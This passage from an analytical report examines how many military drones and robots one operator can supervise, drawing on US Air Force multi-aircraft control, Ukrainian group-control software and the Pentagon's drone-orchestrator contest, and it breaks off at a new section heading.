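In most shifts, only the commander sent orders to the vehicles, but other people took on part of the commander's job by helping to decide what to order. A team member told the commander which plan or tactic to issue, for example a search of a particular building. The experimenter who collected the workload data also relayed radio messages. Outside, safety spotters watched the vehicles, and others revived neutralised drones and changed batteries. Adams and colleagues do not give the size of this crew, so we cannot work out a crew ratio.

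The tags also removed part of the commander's job. A robot that reads a code can identify exactly what it has found, while one that looks at a real street may mistake a civilian for a soldier or report a threat that is not there. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors, or even a few live video feeds, could increase the commander's workload. The exercise therefore tested how well one person could direct the search, but hardly tested how well that person could judge doubtful finds. If each of 80 drones reported one doubtful find every ten minutes, the commander would have to judge eight a minute while also directing the search.

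The commanders' inside knowledge may also have helped. When a tactic did not appear on the display on 17 November, Commander 2 fixed the problem immediately. Commander 1 knew from experience that the route planner might ignore waypoints that were too close together or send a ground robot all the way around the town. A soldier trained only to use the interface might have needed to call an engineer. Adams and colleagues explain that a team member had to act as commander because of cost, safety and the unfinished state of the system. These are good reasons, but the result still applies to two experts and not to operators in general.

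Supervising robots also means performing acceptably, which the workload data do not measure. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but give no performance score. Walker and colleagues report more cautiously that the team identified threats at every building in play and generally achieved at least some of the objectives in each mission. An operator can have a normal workload while missing half the targets, so low workload alone cannot show how many robots one person can supervise.

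### Adams's reply and the next test

In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams stresses that the overload was brief. Periods of high workload passed after three to five minutes, while prolonged overload would have worn the commanders out and made them less safe. When she asked them afterwards whether they had felt unable to continue, they said no. This is compatible with Commander 1's memory of feeling "red lined", since a person can be at the limit for a few minutes and still carry on.

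Her argument is reasonable for fatigue, but a short overload can be dangerous at a critical moment. On 16 November, overload was most frequent around the mass launches, when many drones were flying close together near the launch area.

Adams also points to the difficult conditions. The team worked an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. The command room was so cold that the commanders kept the controllers inside their clothes or used hand warmers before a shift, and gusts reached nearly 30 miles an hour. The trained commanders carried on anyway, which suggests that the result did not depend on an ideal laboratory setting. Adams expects civilian operators, such as those supervising delivery drones, to have better communications than her team had. She calls the result a first step, not "a final solution".

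Her case would be stronger if people outside the team could repeat the result. DARPA planned to demonstrate OFFSET's technology at the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment at Fort Benning in February 2022. A test like that with soldiers as commanders could show how much the result depends on the commander having built the system. Adams's group has since developed a way to estimate visual workload from measurements, so a new test could also include visual workload, which was missing at Fort Campbell.

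## One pilot for several Predators and Reapers: the US Air Force

The US Air Force has had to count the staff for its large armed drones, because for years it had too few. These drones are the MQ-1 Predator, retired in 2018, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Both can watch an area for many hours and fire missiles. Each normally has a crew of two on the ground, a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the camera and other sensors. In the 2000s the Air Force tried to use fewer pilots by having one pilot control up to four Predators at once.

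### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force plans in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft in the air almost around the clock. That time includes the flight to and from the target area, so one patrol may not be enough to watch a distant target continuously. In April 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Air Force staffed these patrols. It reported that a patrol takes about four aircraft, with three in the region and one in the United States for training.

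At any moment, one pilot flies one aircraft, but the Air Force's crew ratio is 10:1, or ten pilots for each patrol. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) adds ten sensor operators to that count. A week has 168 hours, so if ten pilots share one seat that is never empty, each flies about 17 hours a week. The rest of their time goes to leave, days off, administration and further training. Norton suggests thinking of the 20 people as one crew. By comparison, an AC-130H gunship carries a crew of 14 but spends far less time in the air.

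In practice the Air Force often had fewer pilots. GAO found that ratios had varied between 7:1 and 8.5:1, and officials said they had sometimes dropped to 6:1. With six pilots, each has to fly 28 hours a week, which leaves less time for everything else. One unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions in the 2013 fiscal year and only 940 hours of training.

Even ten pilots may have been too few. The ratio was based on a 2008 study that recommended nine pilots, but the study left out some of the squadrons' work, including launching and landing the aircraft. Air Force officials told GAO that the ratio should probably be higher. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), the Air Force made 10:1 the minimum in November 2015 and issued a new staffing standard in 2017.

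Launch and landing need their own crews because the Air Force splits each flight between two places. A small team near the runway overseas launches the aircraft and hands it over to a crew in the United States, who fly the mission by satellite link. The overseas team takes over again for the landing. This keeps most of the crews at home, but it requires more pilots and sensor operators.

Most of the people who staff a drone patrol do not operate the controls. The table totals the jobs listed in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), a graphic published without a source for its figures.

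| Job | People per 24-hour patrol |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Total | 212 |

Ten of the 14 pilots fly the mission, and the other four handle take-off and landing. *Apples and Oranges*, an undated article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a lower total of about 170 people per Predator or Reaper patrol, and about 260 for the high-flying Global Hawk, of whom about 160 analyse images. The totals depend on who is counted, but pilots make up less than 7 per cent of the staff in The Guardian's figures.

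The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009 explains that the Air Force created the job of mission coordinator because crews had more and more information to put together. The Predator still had a crew of two at the controls, but a third person now did part of their work.

### One pilot and four Predators

The Air Force called its new ground station Multi-Aircraft Control. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* reports that testers in Nevada used it in September 2005 to fly two Predators at once on two days and four at once on the next two. The testers had spent six months preparing the training and safety plans. One pilot controlled all four aircraft and could attack a target with one while the other three stood by.

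Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight. The number of aircraft per pilot rose from one to four, but the number per crew member rose only from 0.5 to 0.8.

The system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*. The squadron trained its pilots on real missions. They began with one and two aircraft, had moved up to three by that summer, and were due to reach four by January 2007. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, said the system allowed more flights per pilot and per ground station. Getting more flights from each station mattered because the squadron could have only a limited number of them.

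The design relied on three of the four aircraft needing little attention. While the pilot attacked with one, the others were supposed to fly near stationary targets. Neither Air Force account explains what the pilot did if a second aircraft needed attention during an attack. The second aircraft would have had to wait, as drones did in the MIT experiments, unless another pilot could take it over.

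How often two or more aircraft need the pilot at once depends on how busy they are. If each of four Predators needs the pilot 10 per cent of the time, at random moments, this happens about 5 per cent of the time, or an hour and a quarter a day. If each needs the pilot 30 per cent of the time, it happens about 35 per cent of the time, or more than eight hours a day. Aircraft that support the same battle also tend to get busy together, which makes clashes more frequent than this calculation suggests.

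A squadron could keep a spare pilot and ground station ready to take over an aircraft. But the squadron was already short of stations, and needing a spare pilot on every shift would partly offset the benefit of using fewer pilots.

Predator pilots also had more flying to do than the operators of some similar aircraft. The US Army's version, the Gray Eagle, takes off and lands by itself, and its operator steers by pointing and clicking on a screen. Norton notes that the Air Force's Predator had a point-and-click autopilot too, but kept the stick and throttle.

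### The savings forecast for 2012

Three years after the first mission over Iraq, one pilot per aircraft was still normal. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, told a forum that the service flew one Predator with one crew from one ground station, which he called "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (SatNews, *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”*, 2009). When the Air Force presented its long-term drone plan that year, he said the programme should move toward multi-aircraft control (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*).

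The Air Force was about 100 drone pilots short and expected to need more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. According to the plan, technology, especially multi-aircraft control and autonomy, would solve many of the staffing problems.

A briefing from July 2009, Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, puts numbers on the savings for 50 Reaper patrols:

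- With one pilot per aircraft, each patrol needs ten pilots, which makes 500. Another seven aircraft are always on their way to or from a target area and need 70 more, for a total of 570.
- With multi-aircraft control, which the briefing expected in 2012, each ground station handles two patrols and one aircraft in transit. Each patrol then needs five pilots and the aircraft in transit need none of their own, so the total is 250, a saving of 56 per cent.
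- At some later date, software flies half of the patrols and 25 pilots monitor them. The other half need 125 pilots, for a total of 150. The briefing gives this saving as 64 per cent, but it works out at 74.

The briefing describes a system in which one pilot can fly up to four aircraft, but the forecast for 2012 required only two patrols per pilot, plus an aircraft in transit. This was more cautious than the tests of 2005. A less cautious slide compares a harbour where each crane needs four operators with one where a single operator runs six cranes, and presents this as a 24-fold gain in efficiency. But a crane operator knows what each crane has to lift and where to put it, while a Reaper pilot often does not know what the aircraft will find and may have to decide whether to fire at it.

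The Air Force did not achieve the savings on schedule. In 2014 GAO still described ten pilots per patrol as the requirement. The Air Force had 1,366 drone pilots in December 2013, about 85 per cent of the 1,600 it thought necessary for 65 patrols. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) still gives the Reaper's crew as one pilot and one sensor operator.

Official accounts do not give a clear reason, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Demand probably played a large part. Deptula's briefing shows Predator and Reaper patrols rising from 11 in 2006 to 38 in 2009. To keep up, the Air Force extended pilots' assignments indefinitely, delayed the opening of an advanced weapons school and took instructors out of the training unit to fly missions. Having each pilot fly several aircraft would have eased the pilot shortage, but squadrons with so little time to train would have struggled to teach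 pilots how to do it.

The missions may also have been too busy for one pilot to control several aircraft. Over Iraq and Afghanistan, crews fired missiles, marked targets with a laser for other aircraft and looked for insurgents on the move. A pilot can leave an aircraft alone more easily if it circles over a building than if it follows a car through a town. If commanders mostly wanted aircraft to follow moving targets, three out of four aircraft could rarely have stood by. Testing this explanation would require records of how often pilots in the 2006 squadron had to give up an aircraft, and the Air Force accounts of the system contain none.

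### Three Reapers and a crew of two

Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) took up the idea again in 2023. On 6 December, one of its squadrons flew an experimental mission with several Reapers from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. In a photo caption, AFSOC called it the first attempt to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control. The Air Force had already tested this in 2005, but the mission may have been the first for AFSOC or for its new equipment.

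General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, reports in *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) that a single crew controlled three aircraft using a government-owned control system added to the existing ground station. SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew* reports that the crew, a pilot and a sensor operator, controlled all three for about 30 minutes.

This was more ambitious than the 2005 system in one respect, since two people operated three Reapers, whereas three Predators under multi-aircraft control had one pilot and three sensor operators. But half an hour is a small part of a Reaper's flight, which can last 24 hours or more. The public accounts do not specify whether the aircraft were in transit or watching something, or what the sensor operator did with three cameras. They also include no mention of the crew firing weapons. In a separate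 demonstration, a Reaper launched a small drone, the Altius 600, but this does not show that one crew can manage such a launch while flying two other Reapers.

The missing details matter because the three parts of a flight make very different demands:

- **Transit.** The aircraft follows a route and nobody needs to study the video. One pilot can plausibly look after several aircraft, as long as the software and radio links work and the weather causes no trouble.
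- **Surveillance.** The autopilot can circle over a fixed point, but someone still has to aim each camera and understand what it shows. In the tests by Porat and colleagues, most operators gave up when they had to direct three drones with different tasks.
- **Strike.** The 2005 system let the pilot attack with only one aircraft at a time. The crew has to keep the right target in view and check who is near it, so the other aircraft have to do without them.

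The trial was part of a larger plan called the Adaptive Airborne Enterprise. The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) reports that the plan has five phases and that the first three were under way. In the first, the command replaces its fixed ground stations with lighter equipment that crews could use even in the back of a transport-sized gunship. In the second, a single crew flies several Reapers. Major Joshua Radford of AFSOC told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command was "moving towards" a crew or a single operator with multiple aircraft. Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* quotes the head of the command, who called the plan its top priority for new equipment and promised several more demonstrations over the next few years.

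The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains no detailed results from a later trial with several Reapers and no report of a strike by a crew in charge of more than one. It therefore gives no basis for saying that one crew can routinely run three Reapers in combat.

The Reaper remains in heavy use. Its pilots and sensor operators still work in shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft*. The Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in Iran and wants a simpler, cheaper successor, as Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement* reports. A larger fleet of cheaper aircraft could strengthen the case for multi-aircraft control.

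### Fewer pilots, but how many fewer people?

The 2009 forecast covered only pilots, whose number would have fallen by 320, from 570 to 250. But 50 patrols also need 500 sensor operators, and multi-aircraft control, as the Air Force had tested it, did not replace any of them. Pilots and sensor operators together would have gone from 1,070 to 750, a cut of 30 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for pilots alone. If each patrol takes between 170 and 212 people in total, the 320 fewer pilots would be a reduction of 3 or 4 per cent in everyone involved.

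Even this saving would have depended on the Air Force keeping the number of patrols at 50. With five pilots per patrol, the original 570 pilots could have flown 114 patrols. The extra 64 patrols would have needed roughly 10,000 to 13,000 people besides the pilots, and some 250 more aircraft. Demand had a similar effect without multi-aircraft control. CSIS' *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* finds that remotely piloted aircraft cost less in personnel per flying hour than crewed surveillance aircraft, but high demand prevented an overall cut in staff.

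Saving pilots also helps less if another group is scarcer. In September 2019 the Air Force had 20 per cent fewer Reaper pilots than it had funded positions for, and 28 per cent fewer sensor operators. The 2009 plan already warned of a shortage of intelligence analysts, since more drones produce more video. A squadron that frees half its pilots can't fly more patrols without people to run the cameras and study the video.

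Some savings come from cheaper staff instead of fewer staff. Norton calculates that the Air Force could save about $26 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan by using government civilians for part of the launch and landing work. Using them in operations at home, for example to fly aircraft in transit, could save another $68 million. Uniformed crews would then concentrate on combat. This division may be sensible because transit and strikes require different skills and authority, but somebody still has to fly each aircraft.

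The Air Force's official personnel numbers can make the staff look smaller than it is because they exclude contractors, as the Air Force's plan points out. In 2009 contractors did three quarters of the flight-line maintenance on Predators and Reapers at the Air Force's main combat command and all of it at AFSOC. In November 2026 General Atomics opened a site in North Dakota to support Reaper missions for the US command in Africa (Singsit, 2026, *GA-ASI opens new RSO facility to support AFRICOM MQ-9A missions*). The people who work there should be counted as staff for those missions, whether the Air Force or the company pays them.

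AFSOC's two-person crew could reduce staffing more than the 2005 system did, because it needs fewer sensor operators as well as fewer pilots. Three Reapers would need two people at the controls instead of six. But one sensor operator can't study three video feeds at once. If analysts elsewhere have to watch the other two feeds and tell the crew where to point the cameras, they take over part of the sensor operators' work, and the Air Force may need more analysts for every crew member it cuts.

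## Group control of drones in Ukraine

The US Air Force hoped to use fewer pilots for a few dozen patrols by large aircraft. Ukraine has to find crews for small drones, and it used up an average of more than 200,000 of them a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army. An attack drone with a camera in its nose normally destroys itself on its first flight, so its crew starts again with the next one. In November 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that units at the front had begun using software that lets one operator control several drones.

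### The crew of a small attack drone

The pilot wears goggles and steers the drone. RSI Europe, a drone maker that also trains crews, describes the other jobs. A navigator watches the drone's video on a separate screen, often next to a second picture from a reconnaissance drone, and gives the pilot directions such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly. The navigator usually leads the team and talks to the command post. An explosives engineer fits the charge, which often means leaving cover. If the team uses a relay drone to pass on the radio signal, a fourth person must fly it and keep changing its batteries. A team that moves around also needs a driver.

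Some teams are smaller. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, an officer who commands a drone section in Ukraine's 22nd Mechanized Brigade describes a basic three-person team of a pilot, a spotter and a technician.

When an attack drone flies with a relay drone and a reconnaissance drone, three drones are in the air but only one attacks. The reconnaissance drone has its own team of two or three, so it can take six or seven people to get one attack drone to its target. RSI Europe's analyst concludes that six attack drones need six complete teams and someone to coordinate them.

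As with the Air Force's Predators, sharing a pilot reduces staffing less than it seems to. Four basic teams together have 12 members. If one pilot flies all four drones and nothing else changes, nine remain. The total falls to six only if one spotter can also serve all four drones, which is harder when the drones cover different places.

Good pilots are scarce. For *Teaching the humans in the loop* (2026), Matlack and Gill interviewed people who train Ukrainian crews or build their drones. Interviewees commonly estimated that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. This is a rule of thumb from people with a stake in training, not a measurement, but it fits the account of a deputy commander of the bomber unit Lasar's Group in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026). The deputy commander says applicants say they want to fly and bomb,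 then admit that they have never held a controller.

### How the ministry's system works

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a mission in four steps:

1. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates a route for every drone so that they do not collide.
2. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area on their own, without satellite navigation.
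3. The operator sees all of them in one interface and can switch between them with a click.
4. In the final minutes, the operator takes manual control.

Because the drones fly without GPS, jamming the satellite signal no longer affects them. The ministry's claim that this makes them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare is too strong, however. The ministry also says they keep their bearings through secure communications, which an enemy can try to jam, and the operator also needs a radio link for the manual part.

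The ministry doesn't name a supplier. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, sells a system called Pasika ("apiary") that works in much the same way, according to Hambling's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Forbes, 2025). Pasika drones navigate by signals from the company's nearby radio modules instead of satellites. One of the founders concedes that this is "not centimeter-accurate". An error of several metres hardly matters over open fields but does when a package has to land next to a trench, which is probably one reason a person still flies the last part.

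### Twice as many deliveries

The ministry reports one result, from the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that was among the first to use group control regularly for supply flights. The battalion's cargo deliveries doubled within a month.

Supply flights suit this method because the drones fly repeatedly to known positions and nobody has to search for anything on the way. But the ministry doesn't give the number of drones per operator, so two drones each might have been enough to double the deliveries. It also doesn't say how many deliveries there were before the doubling. An increase from 10 to 20 could be the work of one hard-working crew, but an increase from 500 to 1,000 would mean a change in how the battalion supplies its positions.

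Loss figures are also missing. Suppose the battalion flew 100 missions in the first month, making 90 deliveries and losing 10 drones, then flew 220 in the second, making 180 deliveries and losing 40 drones. Its losses would have quadrupled while its deliveries only doubled.

More drones, more crews or better weather may also have contributed. To isolate the software's effect, the ministry would need to compare the battalion with a similar one that got the same drones without the software, or at least report deliveries per operator per hour.

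A regional recruitment office, cited in InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026), says that group control reduces the load on operators. The office gives no measurements and has a reason to make the job sound easier. The load could instead rise, because the software handles the easy part of each flight and leaves the operator to handle the difficult endings one after another.

### Why the last few minutes limit the ratio

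Manual control at the end of the flight limits how many drones one operator can supervise, even with better route planning. The times in the following example are invented because the ministry mentions only "final minutes".

Suppose each ending takes three minutes. The drones must then arrive at least three minutes apart, so one operator can make at most 20 deliveries an hour. If five drones set out together on similar routes, they arrive together, and the last one waits 12 minutes for its turn. The software can avoid this by launching them at three-minute intervals.

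The number of drones one operator can keep busy depends on the distance. If a drone flies 15 minutes each way, spends 12 minutes on the ground for a new battery and cargo, and needs the operator for 3 minutes, its cycle takes 45 minutes and fan-out is 45 / 3 = 15. If the destination is half as far away, the cycle takes 30 minutes and fan-out is 10. The operator makes 20 deliveries an hour in both cases but needs more drones for the longer route, so a higher fan-out doesn't mean that more cargo arrives.

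Real operators would manage fewer deliveries. If they need 30 seconds to understand each new picture, the limit drops to about 17 an hour. The schedule also has no slack. If gusty wind makes one ending take five minutes, every drone behind it is two minutes late, and a loaded drone uses up its battery while it hovers. Someone on the ground would also have to load a drone every three minutes.

A pilot who flew the same route by hand would spend 33 minutes on each delivery and make fewer than two an hour. On these numbers, group control could increase deliveries per pilot about elevenfold. The Da Vinci Wolves reported a doubling. If real flights resemble the illustration, either the groups were very small or something other than pilots' time, such as the supply of drones, batteries or cargo, limited deliveries.

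Pilots in Lasar's Group each run up to five bombers. Euromaidan Press reports that the group's targets can lie 35 to 60 kilometres away and that the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. Assuming each strike takes three minutes of the pilot's attention, five bombers need 15 minutes of it during a flight of at least 53 minutes. By the same arithmetic, one pilot could run 17 bombers, but the last would strike 48 minutes after the first, giving the defenders plenty of time to react. With five, the gap is 12 minutes. A supply unit can accept staggered arrivals more easily than a bomber unit can.

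The method helps much less if a drone needs attention for most of its flight. Sine Engineering's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that 70 to 80 per cent of the demand for autonomy is in reconnaissance. A small drone with his company's software flies itself to an observation point and stays there for 30 to 40 minutes while the pilot turns the camera. If it spends 35 minutes there and flies 10 minutes each way, fan-out is 55 / 35, or about 1.6. Chulyk says one operator can run several such drones, but that is possible only if nobody has to watch each camera feed continuously.

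### Attacks with several drones

The best-documented use of group control for strikes involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that quotes a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software in more than 100 operations. The unit usually flew three drones, often one for reconnaissance and two to attack a trench. Other units had flown up to eight drones together, and Swarmer had tested 25.

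The officer also said that a mission took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. Nine people would make up three ordinary teams of three. With the software, three people run three drones, so there is still one person per drone, even if only one person gives the orders. The real crew may be larger, because the three don't include the technician who loads the bombs.

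Defense One quotes a much higher figure from Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, who said in September 2025 that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. The two figures are compatible because the officer spoke only for his own unit. Kupriienko's total doesn't show how many operations involved more than one drone, so the officer's account is the better guide to what a group attack looks like.

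| System | Drones | Run by | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's group control | Not given | One operator | Ministry |
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | One pilot | Press report |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 | Crew of three | Officer quoted in the press |
| Pasika | "Small numbers" | One operator | Press report |
| 3DTech | Up to 5 | One ground station | Company |

According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the system in the last row is for drones that trail a thin optical fibre instead of using radio. Jamming can't break this link, but several people may still work at a single ground station.

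Some sources also give much larger numbers, but these don't measure how many drones one person can supervise. Kryzhanivska's limit of 690 units for Swarmer's system is the number that can connect to it at once. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with 117 drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot, a ratio of one to one, although Tollast's commentary for RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like" because of the drones' autopilot and image-recognition software.

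An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in *Stronger together*, found Pasika highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. The ratio doesn't capture this benefit, which comes from having drones wait close to the target. They fly to an area and circle there until the operator orders them to strike. If three drones are already circling and each strike takes three minutes, the operator can finish all three strikes in nine minutes without waiting for another drone to fly in. This doesn't raise the limit of 20 strikes an hour over a whole day, but it helps during an assault, which may last only a few minutes.

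Early Swarmer missions overloaded the radio network, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. This may be partly because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of drones. If every drone exchanges data with every other, three drones have 3 connections, eight have 28 and 25 have 300. Designers can reduce the traffic by having drones pass messages along a chain, but then losing one drone may cut off others.

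Automation can also add work on the ground. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. Ground robots are further behind in automation. The company DevDroid lets its robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a radio link, because cratered dirt roads are hard for an autopilot to handle.

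### Coordinating a flight and choosing a target

Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reports that Swarmer's drones can decide the order of their attacks among themselves and adapt if a battery runs low. If an operator sends two bombers against a trench and the software lets the one with less battery go first, the software has coordinated the attack, but a person chose the target. If the software finds two trenches and decides which one to bomb, it has chosen the target itself. A headline about a swarm that attacks "autonomously" can describe either case. Mistakes in choosing a target are more serious than mistakes in the order of attack because they can kill the wrong people rather than just waste a bomb.

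According to the companies, people still choose the targets or approve the strikes. Kupriienko says in Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* that a person should be responsible for key decisions. The software proposes the best way to reach a target, and a person makes the final decision to strike. With Pasika, the operator looks through the drones' cameras and picks the targets. These statements describe how the systems are meant to work, but they don't establish how long operators look before approving a strike or how often they refuse.

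Some functions fall between coordinating drones and choosing targets. Pasika's drones can carry guidance units from other companies that steer the drone into a target once the operator has marked it on the screen. The operator still chooses the target but no longer has to fly the final approach. If this cuts the operator's part from three minutes to 30 seconds, the limit in the illustration rises from 20 strikes an hour to 120. At that pace the operator has half a minute to find, check and approve each target, and it is doubtful that this satisfies the legal duties of someone who approves a strike.

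Software can also find possible targets for a person to approve. RBC-Ukraine describes a British demonstration, developed with Ukrainian help, in which drones located a mock armoured column and an operator then approved a simulated attack. The operator doesn't have to search for targets but mostly sees what the software has picked out, so automation bias is a risk even though a person approves every strike.

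There is pressure to automate more of the operator's work. Marc Lange, an adviser whom Kryzhanivska quotes, argues that a person in the loop is too slow for the final stretch of an attack, and says Ukrainian companies have long automated that stretch without advertising it. His claim comes from a social media post and is not a documented case, but automatic steering towards a marked target would fit his description. Swarmer's stated goal, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, is to "replace all UAV operators", although a person still sets the objective in the company's model.

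For now, cost favors piloted drones. Chulyk estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, roughly three to four times the $700 price of a piloted night drone that can lock on to a target. His company, which sells the automation, argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions, which would make it the cheaper choice. If pilots are scarcer than drones, the automated drone may be worth buying even if it replaces only two piloted ones.

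### Evidence from Russia

Russia seems to be relying on large numbers of people. It plans an Unmanned Systems Force of 165,000, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, and Matlack and Gill cite a Russian aim to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030. An army with so many operators has less need to give each of them several drones. However, RBC-Ukraine reports, without giving details, that Russia is developing its own swarms.

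With the right planning software, one team or even one operator can direct dozens of large drones. Tollast writes that without such software, Russia's long-range salvos of hundreds of drones have been less efficient than smaller ones. If he is right, Russia can launch more drones at once than its planners can coordinate well. But a long-range drone that follows a fixed route doesn't have to wait for a pilot to steer it at the end of its flight, so the problem for its operators is planning before take-off.

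Russian crews also combine drones in pairs. Molloy describes how the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone, carries a smaller attack drone partway to the target and releases it. This extends the range of the attack, but it uses two aircraft to deliver one weapon and doesn't show that one person controls both. None of these accounts gives the number of drones per Russian operator, so they don't show whether Russian crews are ahead of or behind Ukrainian ones.

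## Ratios written into requirements: the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

Ukrainian units adopted group control because they were short of pilots, while the Pentagon has made it a requirement for software it wants to buy. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO), software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of air, land and sea vehicles. DIU, the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group offered up to $100 million in prizes and gave companies 12 days to apply (DIU, 2026).

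The warfare group continues the work of Replicator, an effort to buy thousands of drones quickly. The US Navy's earlier experiments, described in Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), offer little to build on. One used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another flew drones through choreographed routines.

### What the contest asks for

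The software must accept orders by voice, text or touch and turn them into instructions for the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the warfare group, wants people to command in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Companies supply only software, which must work with existing vehicles after minimal modification, according to NextGen Defense. The aim is for ordinary service members to be able to use it without special training, whereas the commanders in OFFSET had spent years building their system.

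In its announcement, DIU specifies a single operator but gives no number of vehicles and no measure of the operator's performance. It asks for control "at the fleet level", which could mean five boats or several hundred.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the detailed guidance. One puts craft 1 to 5 into a formation. Another tells vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second order is much harder to supervise because the vehicles have to decide later whether a threat has crossed the line.

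Suppose an operator orders ten boats to respond to any threat that crosses a line. A fishing vessel crosses it, and the boats' software classifies the vessel as a threat. The operator sees the mistake and cancels the response, but jamming has cut off four of the boats, so those four set out while the other six stay where they are. If the display still shows all ten as under command, the operator will believe the problem is solved.

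The guidance addresses this danger by requiring the software to keep working when connections come and go, and to show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". Donovan adds that the human should always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Both requirements concern the operator's situation awareness, and the contest can check them only by asking operators what they believe and comparing their answers with the facts.

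### The stages and the missing results

Selected companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days, and DIU planned about six months of increasingly difficult stages called sprints. A company that fails a sprint is eliminated, and no new company can join after the first sprint. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), based on Bloomberg reporting, describes five phases that start with software, move to live vehicles and end with missions from "launch to termination". DIU promised that companies would work alongside operators and prove their products in an operational environment.

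Different companies may supply different parts of one system. OpenAI joined two of the selected competitors, but its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). This division limits the direct effect of a translation error, but the operator still has to deal with errors from every part of the system. If, for example, the translation is right 98 per cent of the time, the plan 97 per cent and the execution 95 per cent, and the errors are independent, only about 90 per cent of orders turn out as intended. An operator who gives 30 orders an hour would then have about three failures an hour to notice.

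On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest was complete. According to Newsroom America, a senior official said the team was building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but the announcement gave no figures. Even a measured reduction would be hard to interpret without the number of vehicles, because software might make five boats easier to run without allowing the same person to run ten.

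The official, Max Strasiser, is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt. The leaders of that office have also set deadlines for establishing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The office therefore has reason to want usable software soon, which makes it more important that the published results include the failed runs.

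Figures are available for a separate Pentagon test, Swarm Forge. On 8 January 2026, one leading drone and three attack drones struck three mock tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader identifies what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts can be true if the drone found the tanks and the operator confirmed them, but then the operator's contribution depends on how carefully they checked. A video of less than a minute and a half is not enough to determine this.

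### Fifty drones that fly as one block

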